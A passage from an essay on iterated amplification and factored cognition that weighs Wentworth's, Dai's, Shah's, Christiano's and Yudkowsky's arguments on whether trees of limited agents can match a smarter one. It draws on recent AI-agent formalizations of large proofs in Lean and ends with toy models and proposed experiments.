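In the tram example, suppose moving the pipes under the chosen street costs too much. The cheapest solution may be to run the tram down the next street. A helper who has read only about pipes can't suggest this, and a helper working on routes doesn't know about the problem. The overseer might connect the two, but only if the first helper reports more than a price. The overseer would catch some of these cases by asking every helper what change elsewhere would make their part much easier.

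This objection is strongest against low-bandwidth oversight, which leaves almost no room for overlap.

### How persuasive errors rise through a tree

Wentworth's most original argument applies even if everyone in the tree is honest. Suppose a helper far down the tree ignores the assigned question and instead makes a stirring argument that whoever asked the top question urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing enough, the next person passes it up, and so does the one after that. In a huge tree with many such messages, the ones that reach the top are those people find hardest to resist, and whether they are true matters less.

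To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leaves of a tree produce 10,000 wrong answers, 100 of them unusually persuasive. At each level, people catch 90 percent of the ordinary ones but only 10 percent of the persuasive ones.

| | Ordinary errors left | Persuasive errors left |
|---|---|---|
| At the leaves | 9,900 | 100 |
| After one level of checking | 990 | 90 |
| After two levels | 99 | 81 |
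| After three levels | 10 | 73 |

Checking removes more than 99 percent of the errors, so the tree is far more accurate than its leaves. But about seven in eight of the remaining errors are persuasive, and the overseer at the top would have difficulty catching them. Giving the most sceptical of several judges something close to a veto, as the best setting in Ought's film-review study did, would stop more of them, but it would also reject more true claims.

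Wentworth added that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without meaning to. This makes the answers more persuasive and helps them spread.

Another reader asked whether the tree would do better if its members could run experiments. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic, because an experiment can stop a false claim that argument alone would not. He also thought copies of himself would watch for persuasive errors, but he distrusted this thought because most people probably believe a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and he thinks most of them are wrong.

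### Would identical copies coordinate better?

Wei Dai, who had used translation to criticize Christiano's scheme, thought Wentworth relied too much on existing institutions. People in a company have different interests, even if most of them are trying to help, but copies of one person would share values. According to the economic theories Dai had studied, conflicting interests cause most of the waste in organizations. If everyone wanted the same thing, it would be puzzling that large firms exist at all, since everyone could work as an independent contractor.

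Dai's second point was about cost. Companies have to limit how many coordinators they employ, but a tree could add them cheaply.

Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are already decent people who want to help. He thinks the harder problem is credit assignment, or working out which people or decisions led to a good or bad result. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Similarly, prices are useful because they give people information about what a resource is worth elsewhere, which they would need even if nobody were selfish.

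A third person supported this with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Most of the negotiating stopped, although nobody had become less selfish.

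Dai accepted that working out other people's costs takes a lot of effort, but pointed out that an ideal tree has unlimited free labour. Wentworth came closest to explaining why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough when he noted that companies don't spend most of their budgets on coordinators, which suggests that extra ones soon stop being useful. But he also argued against this, saying that managers may hire too few coordinators because they don't want rivals for influence, a motive that copies with the same goals wouldn't have.

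Dai's question is a good one for HCH, where extra labour uses no resources. It is a weaker defence of any system people could build, because every copy uses computing time. Dai himself was sceptical of HCH for other reasons.

### Working out a protocol once

Rohin Shah also thought a tree would avoid much of the politics of a real bureaucracy. He imagined each member as an AI system that tries to do its task and has none of a person's other desires. Wentworth doubted this, since most of the proposals he had seen use models that imitate people.

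Shah's strongest point was that every employee has to learn a company's procedures for working together, so an elaborate procedure takes more effort to teach as the company grows. If one model fills every position in the tree, researchers have to develop and teach the procedure only once.

Suppose a good method for splitting and combining work takes 1,000 hours to develop and 40 hours to learn. A company with 1,000 employees would spend 41,000 hours on it, while researchers training a single model would spend 1,040. A method that takes far too much time for the company could therefore be worthwhile for a tree of copies of that model. Existing companies are also a poor guide to how well people *could* split problems, because they have never been able to spend the time the best methods require.

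Wentworth accepted this argument. He replied that if the whole case for HCH rests on it, proposals should make it much more central, and researchers should urgently test such protocols on people. He credited Ought with doing roughly that. Shah thought the Relay players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol beforehand, though he wasn't very confident. He had predicted Relay's poor results but disagreed with Wentworth about what they meant for trees of copies.

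### Does size help?

Shah's remaining argument was that amplification could use strategies no company has tried, because its trees of agents could be far larger than any human organization. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The trend might reverse at some enormous size, but he said that anyone could defend any idea by supposing such a reversal. Shah conceded that his argument works only if a small team already does slightly better than one person.

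The evidence on small teams is encouraging. AI Impacts' preliminary survey, *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), reports that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence at mental tasks. Both men also expected a small team of copies of themselves to do much better than one copy.

People agree less about companies. One reader argued that nearly every startup that sells for more than $100 million has over 100 employees. Wentworth thought that large headcounts are more often a result of success than a cause of it, and pointed out that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Either way, a large company's output doesn't show that its problems split into small pieces. A hundred people can do more in a month than one person, but factored cognition requires that they do it without anyone taking on a large piece,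 and most companies have employees who spend years on a single product.

### Two very large proofs

Recent teams of AI agents are closer to Shah's tree than any company is, because many copies of one model can work under the same instructions. The most impressive examples come from mathematics. Wentworth had said he would be much more optimistic about splitting problems in mathematics than in anything that touches the real world, so the details of these examples are more informative than their success, which fits his view as well as Shah's.

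One example is Anthropic's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The other is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. (Groups describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group.) About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

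The work on Fermat's Last Theorem supports Shah's point about protocols. The shared record that ended the agents' early confusion was a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. A few researchers built it, and dozens of agents could then use it at once. The later team of 1,000 agents worked without such a platform, and its size at least didn't make it collapse.

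### How much of the split did people supply?

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied heavily on earlier human work. Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and built on mathematics already formalized in Lean. Anthropic mentions an 86-page plan that mathematicians were using for only the first phase of their own project. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Fewer than 3 percent went unused, as one would expect of a team that knew the route in advance, although this count excludes failed attempts.

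Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work, drew a similar distinction in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalization can now do.

The agents working on the classification also started with a plan. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show the plan they gave the agents, which has 108 milestones and draws its statements from 139 papers and books. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, instead credits the AI system with dividing the proof into those milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Both accounts could be true if the system helped draft the plan. Either way, mathematicians had found most of the intermediate results decades earlier.

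The agents still had a lot of splitting to do. The finished work contains 2.05 million declarations (Lean's definitions and statements), or about 5,400 for each of the 380 tasks. Published proofs skip steps that experts find obvious, and the agents had to supply them. But filling in the steps between two known statements is much easier than deciding which statements to aim for.

Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a text that people had organized even more thoroughly, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry whose statements have permanent tags.

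The most revealing part of the classification project came when a published argument from 1986 turned out to rely on a false claim. 虎嗅网 reports that the team worked with two specialists, Lyons and Solomon, and filled the gap by proving a new theorem using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. The agents were therefore not just copying, but when the human way of splitting the problem failed, human experts helped repair it.

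A system called FormaTheoria had to do more of the organizing itself. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that researchers at Tsinghua University and their colleagues gave it scattered papers instead of a prepared list of statements. It worked out which results depended on which others, broke large goals into smaller theorems, and recorded failed approaches so that agents wouldn't repeat them. It formalized four important theorems from the classification in about seven months. Working on independent pieces in parallel made it 4.2 times faster, but changes that could affect the whole project had to be made one at a time.

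This is better evidence that agents can find ways to split a problem, since nobody had listed the dependencies for them. But the papers contained the main ideas, and the system stopped and passed anything doubtful to a person.

### What a computer check changes

The original proof of the classification was the work of a large organization in which most people shared a goal. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker study the part that trust and consensus played in it. Mathematicians announced that the proof was complete in 1983, but a large gap remained until 2004, when two of them filled it in more than 1,200 pages. The false claim from 1986 lasted even longer. Wentworth predicts these kinds of failure for a tree of well-meaning people who can't check everything they rely on.

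Lean prevents many of these problems. A persuasive but invalid proof can't be passed up the tree, because Lean rejects it. The overseer doesn't need to know which helper is a real expert. Credit assignment also becomes easier, since Lean identifies the step that failed.

The benefit is greatest in long arguments, where even rare errors add up. In FormaTheoria's network for one theorem, the longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels.

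Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, so an agent could prove a slightly different theorem and Lean would accept it. FormaTheoria's developers count faithfulness to the original papers among their main difficulties, and they use independent reviewers as well as Lean. This is Wentworth's problem of conveying the top question, though mathematicians can at least write the question down precisely, unlike an owner who wants a good contract or a city that wants a good tram line.

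## Whether skill or intelligence limits the tree

The agents that produced those Lean proofs were already good at mathematics, so their success doesn't show whether a tree of less able agents could have done the same work with better overseers or more time. Christiano thinks it could, provided each agent is above some threshold of ability. An agent above the threshold is *universal*, meaning that enough copies of it, suitably organized, could reach any conclusion a more able agent could. Extra intelligence would then save time but wouldn't expand what the tree can eventually do.

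### Two billion years of arithmetic

The argument's premise is that every difficult insight is a chain of smaller, easier ones. An agent that can take the small steps and keep track of them should eventually reach the difficult insights. According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Christiano thinks chimpanzees are below the threshold for doing this and most people past a certain level of intelligence are above it.

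The FAQ illustrates this with someone who has an IQ of 120, knows only arithmetic and wants to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. It assumes that:

- a person with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years;
- a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that someone with an IQ of 180 makes in one;
- the same ratio holds between 140 and 160, and between 120 and 140.

The person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion.

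This sounds absurd for a person but much less so for a tree. Two billion years of work without a break is about 10¹⁴ ten-minute pieces. If each person consults two others, a tree with 47 levels has that many leaves. The more intelligent person's 2,000 years would take 27 levels. If the work divided perfectly and each round of amplification and distillation added one level, only 20 extra rounds would make up for a difference of 60 IQ points.

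Nobody has measured the ratio of 100, but its exact size hardly matters as long as it is finite. It isn't finite if the proof needs even one idea that a person with an IQ of 140 would never have, however much time they had. The first assumption is also doubtful. The FAQ defends it by pointing out that people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics, but those people had teachers, books and colleagues who told them when they were wrong.

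The phrase "suitably organized" also leaves out a lot of work. The FAQ asks how to find people other than Christiano who can split tasks well. It answers that Ought was gathering data and, if that went well, would have many public examples.

### What two worked examples automated

Ought showed how few decisions a person may have to make for a tree to carry out any computation. It used the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function. For example, λx.x is the function that takes an input, x, and returns it unchanged. The language can still express any program.

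Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering program called Affable, which records how a person answers a question and repeats those actions when the same situation comes up again. He used it to work out the values of two expressions:

- (λx.x)(λy.y) gives a function to the function that returns its input. The result is λy.y.
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z) gives two inputs to a function that returns the first. The result is λw.w.

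After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression without help, including ones that compute powers and ones that loop forever. Elkins checked this by reading the recorded actions as computer code.

Two examples can be enough because evaluation takes only a few kinds of step, such as storing an input and looking it up later. Only the second example requires the evaluator to look past a more recently stored input, y, to find x. The recorded actions also work for any expression, since they treat its parts as pointers.

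Once Affable had the recording, Elkins's intelligence made no difference. But when he answered the questions, he was reproducing a known design for evaluating expressions, the CEK machine, step by step, rather than discovering one. The demonstration shows that a tree can follow any procedure somebody gives it, but not whether the tree could have found the procedure.

Finding the right program for a task can be hopeless without some guidance. If the program is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length. A tree that tried them all could eventually compute anything, as long as it could recognize success and stop the programs that loop forever, but it would take too long to be useful. The people in Ought's Mosaic sessions could also have carried out any program in principle, yet they worked for more than an hour on reading-comprehension questions that one person answers in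 ten minutes.

The same gap appears in Christiano's search for a "core" of simple questions and responses. In *Universality and security amplification*, he notes that a core must exist if people are universal at all, because it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. The hard part is finding a *small* core, which he thinks requires a better understanding of intelligence.

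If researchers did find one, the intelligence of individual participants would matter very little while the tree was running. As Saunders argued in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a low-bandwidth overseer can do no more than a lookup table. Any intelligence would have to come from whoever filled in the table.

### A stricter kind of universality

Being able to run any program is too weak a standard, so Christiano tried to define a stronger one in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He wanted a team to be better informed than any simpler computation, so that the computation couldn't contain useful information that the team had missed.

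We find out what the team believes by asking it. For a computation, we may use any reasonable method of working out its beliefs. Someone who watches a chess program, for instance, might conclude from its moves that it believes Black is winning. The team *dominates* the computation if an observer who learned what both believed would always go along with the team. In symbols,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

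Here X is any quantity with a limited range, 𝔼 is the observer's expectation, 𝔼¹ is the team's, and 𝔼² is the computation's. Φ is what the observer has learned about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the team expects a tram line to have 11,000 riders a day and a forecasting program predicts 14,000. If the team dominates the program, the observer should expect 11,000, because the team has already accounted for anything useful in the program's forecast.

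No team of fixed size can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the team grow with the computation it has to dominate. He hopes that a tree with k times the budget can dominate a tree with the original budget, where k is the same however large the trees are. Keeping k constant is much more demanding than being able to finish eventually.

A rival program looks manageable if it draws conclusions from a few rules, such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies", because the team can check whether the rules explain past cases and then follow the same deductions. A program that simulates every atom in a room is harder, because the team has to translate facts about atoms into facts about the people there.

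Christiano worries most about methods that work without any explanation of why. For example, a computer might search through millions of simple programs and keep one that labels photographs correctly. The team can't ignore that program, since its record is a good reason to trust it. But a clear argument for why it works may be far longer than the program, or may not exist. Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner could learn to interpret such a method from its successes, although he calls this part speculative. He doesn't think any of the practical systems he lists would be universal without additional ideas.

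The definition also makes domain knowledge matter again. Christiano says a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Restricting what people may read causes the same problem, because they can't use know-how that applies only to long texts. A tree could therefore fail to meet the definition even if everyone in it were brilliant.

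### Mathematicians who live for a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that many limited minds would add up to an exceptional one. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagines copies of an agent that each run for one day. Each copy starts with arithmetic and is clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization.

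This method trains neural networks using information about how steeply the error changes and how that steepness itself changes. Writing out the second kind of information in full would take a table, the Hessian, with a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers, but the method gets what it needs without doing so. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use it, and a person who doesn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with one.

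The only way he could see for the agents to succeed was to act as parts of a machine running a program that none of them understood. An immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine could do that. But the dog's good nature wouldn't affect what the machine did, and he thought the agents' good intentions wouldn't either. He was even less hopeful about people with an IQ of 90, and wasn't sure that any number of them, living for one day each, would invent the wheel.

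Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he couldn't use Yudkowsky's example. He thought amplification could do tasks that looked harder to him, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

The two large proofs that AI teams formalized don't settle whether skill or intelligence is the limit either, since people had supplied most of the plan. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle also leaves the question open, because their small model didn't have to find the strategy.

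Yudkowsky also described a neural network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs, but eventually stops improving. Copying its final state into a new network doesn't help, because the new network gets no outside information about which moves are better. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time. Both therefore think the starting agent limits what amplification can achieve, but they disagree about how high that limit is for people.

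### How long it takes to catch up

A discussion below Yudkowsky's post suggests where a threshold might come from. A defender of amplification asked whether 100,000 scientists, each working for a week, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. They would have over 1,900 times as much working time. The reader who had raised the doubt thought they probably could, but was sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, although they would have 19 million years between them.

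The less time each person has, the larger the share of it they spend catching up. A scientist with a week might need a day or two to learn what the others have found, and could spend the rest adding to it. In ten minutes, nobody can learn enough to add anything, so the knowledge would have to be spread over people who each understood only a fragment.

Suppose each person has a week to work on a project, and one of them needs two days to learn its current state. That person has five days left for new work. A slower learner who needs eight days never contributes anything, and hiring more slow learners doesn't help. But if an overseer reorganizes the notes so that everyone can learn them in half the time, the slow learner needs four days and has three left. In this example, intelligence determines whether a person can learn the project in time to contribute, and the overseer's skill can reduce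 the intelligence required.

Spreading knowledge among several people might also work better than the sceptic expected. The defender suggested that a theory could be "whatever satisfies both A and B", with one person responsible for A and another for B, so that neither has to understand the whole theory. Yudkowsky asked whether people could then use the theory as flexibly as someone who did understand it.

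### Could a tree match Ramanujan?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, often without being able to say where they came from. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) asks whether HCH would be better informed than an AI system that found theorems the way he did, as Christiano's definition of epistemic dominance requires. Spelling out each step in words is a good way to check Ramanujan's results, but it's much less clear that it would have produced them.

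The post gives a puzzle as an example. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. What are n and x? Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

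A tree can solve this puzzle without such insight. The condition is the same as x² = n(n + 1)/2, so an overseer can give each of the 451 values of n to a different helper. Only n = 288 works, which gives x = 204.

An overseer who wants a general solution could also ask about shorter streets. The first values of n that work are 1, 8, 49 and 288. From the third onwards, each is six times the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 2. This rule gives 1,681 next, which also works, and continuing it produces every solution. Schoenfeld taught his students to try small cases and look for a pattern, so an overseer could learn to find this rule without being a genius.

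Most of Ramanujan's results are far harder to find by listing cases. For those, people in the tree might propose many formulas and test each one. If one proposal in a million is right, three million proposals give about a 95 percent chance of including a right one. The defender of amplification in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post accepted that such a search could imitate flashes of insight, but warned that a powerful search may turn up a proposal that fools the people who evaluate it. The tree then needs a safe way to evaluate proposals, and that task has to split into parts too.

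One reader of the Ramanujan post guessed that HCH would have to study the theorem-finding system, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. The reader doubted that this would take little computation. If the system takes a million steps and understanding it takes ten times as many, the tree needs ten million. If the number of steps needed for understanding grows with the square of the system's steps, the tree needs a trillion. HCH would eventually succeed, but Christiano's definition allows only a fixed multiple of the original compute budget. Someone else in the discussion suggested a weaker aim, rejecting any computation that the tree can't understand within its budget. This would be safer, but an AI system restricted in that way couldn't use insights that nobody could explain.

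Another reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggests that Ramanujan didn't think in a wholly different way from other brilliant mathematicians, so anyone who can imitate Fields Medal-winning mathematicians should be able to imitate him. That may be true, but it assumes that the tree already contains exceptional people or good imitations of them, while Yudkowsky was asking about ordinary people.

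### A simple model of tree size

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how skill and intelligence might trade off. Suppose the top question is 64 times harder than the hardest question anyone can answer directly. The overseer splits it into three parts, each a fraction k as hard as the whole, and people keep splitting until the parts are easy enough to answer. A skilled overseer finds splits with a low k.

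| k | Levels | Leaves | Levels if people are twice as able | Leaves if people are twice as able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 729 | 5 | 243 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 531,441 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 1.16 billion | 16 | 43 million |
| 1 or more | No end | No end | No end | No end |

Improving the splits from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the tree about 1.6 million times smaller. To get down to six levels without better splits, people would have to be about 17 times as able. Doubling everyone's ability makes the tree 3 times smaller when the splits are good and 27 times smaller when they are bad. An experiment with unskilled overseers might therefore make intelligence look more important than it is in a well-run tree.

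If k is 1 or more, the parts never get easier. Greater ability then helps only if it lets someone answer the original question without decomposing it.

Iterated amplification never builds the full tree, so counting leaves overstates the harm from poor splits. Each round trains a model to do what one more level of the tree would have done. With perfect distillation, poor splits would increase the number of rounds from 6 to 19, which is a tolerable delay.

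When distillation is imperfect, however, skill can determine whether the process works at all. Suppose every round of training loses a quarter of what the team could do. With k at 0.5, the team handles questions twice as hard as the model could alone, and the newly trained model keeps three-quarters of that, so it improves by half each round. It can answer the top question by itself after 11 rounds. With k at 0.8, the team handles questions only 1.25 times as hard, and three-quarters of 1.25 is less than 1, so the model gets worse every round.

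The model leaves out errors, which can ruin a long chain of exact steps even if they are rare. It also ignores the work of combining answers, which someone has to do at every node that isn't a leaf, 364 times in the smallest tree built by people of ordinary ability and 581 million times in the largest. Real splits aren't uniform, either. If even one part is as hard as its parent, and stays that way however people split it, the tree never finishes. This was Wentworth's objection.

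Its most important omission is that intelligence may determine k. If people who are twice as able also find splits of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the tree shrinks from 1.16 billion leaves to 59,049. That is almost 20,000 times smaller, compared with 27 times smaller if k stays at 0.8. Someone who saw only the better splits might attribute them to skill. A link between intelligence and better splits is plausible, since Schunn and Anderson's undergraduates with higher mathematics scores were much more likely to keep the main question in mind when they chose what to investigate.

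### What would count for each answer

Researchers could find out what limits a tree by separately varying the quality of the splits, the ability of the people or models that work on the parts, and the total budget. They would then measure which problems the tree can solve and how quickly.

| What limits the tree | Better splits | Abler participants | A much larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Solves new problems | Solves the same problems faster | Helps little |
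| Intelligence | Solves the same problems faster | Solves new problems | Helps little |
| A threshold of both | Helps only if participants are able enough | Helps only if the splits are good enough | Helps once both conditions hold |
| The problem's structure | Helps little | Helps only if someone can do the problem whole | Helps little |

The last column directly tests universality. If a weaker model starts well behind a stronger one but catches up when its tree gets 100 times the budget, that would support Christiano's claim that ability only saves time. If the weaker model's results level off while the stronger model's keep rising, it has reached a ceiling. The two trees would have to use splits of the same quality, because poor splits can also cause a ceiling.

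The best evidence that skill is the limit would come from giving ordinary participants problems already split up by an expert who knows the solution. If they then solve problems they had failed to solve before, they were able enough to do the parts and had lacked only the plan. This wouldn't show that ordinary people can learn to write such a plan. That would require evidence that training improves how they split problems they didn't train on.

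The same experiment could instead suggest that intelligence is the limit. If participants still fail with an expert's splits, a generous budget and all the background facts they ask for, better training in decomposition probably won't help them. More intelligent participants who know no more about the subject should then do clearly better. More capable language models usually know more as well, so researchers would need to test them with questions about invented subjects that none of the models had seen.

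If participants need a threshold level of both skill and intelligence, training should do almost nothing for the weakest and a great deal for those just above the threshold. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, better subquestions helped the middling answerer most, which is weak evidence for this. But those questions were short, with at most three parts, so the result may not carry over to a deep tree. Stronger evidence would be a sudden improvement at the point where participants can learn the state of the project and still have time to add to it. Better notes should then lower that point, allowing less able participants to contribute.

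Some problems may have a structure that nobody can split well, however skilled or intelligent they are. Translation is a candidate, for the reasons Dai gave. Evidence for this would be a problem that one person can solve alone in a few weeks, but that a tree of equally able people can't solve in any amount of time, even with splits written by the person who solved it. Varying the time each participant gets would show how large the smallest workable piece is. If the tree succeeds with a day per person but fails with ten minutes, the problem can be split, but not as finely as iterated amplification needs. Failure at every time limit would be stronger evidence, though it couldn't rule out a better split that nobody has thought of.
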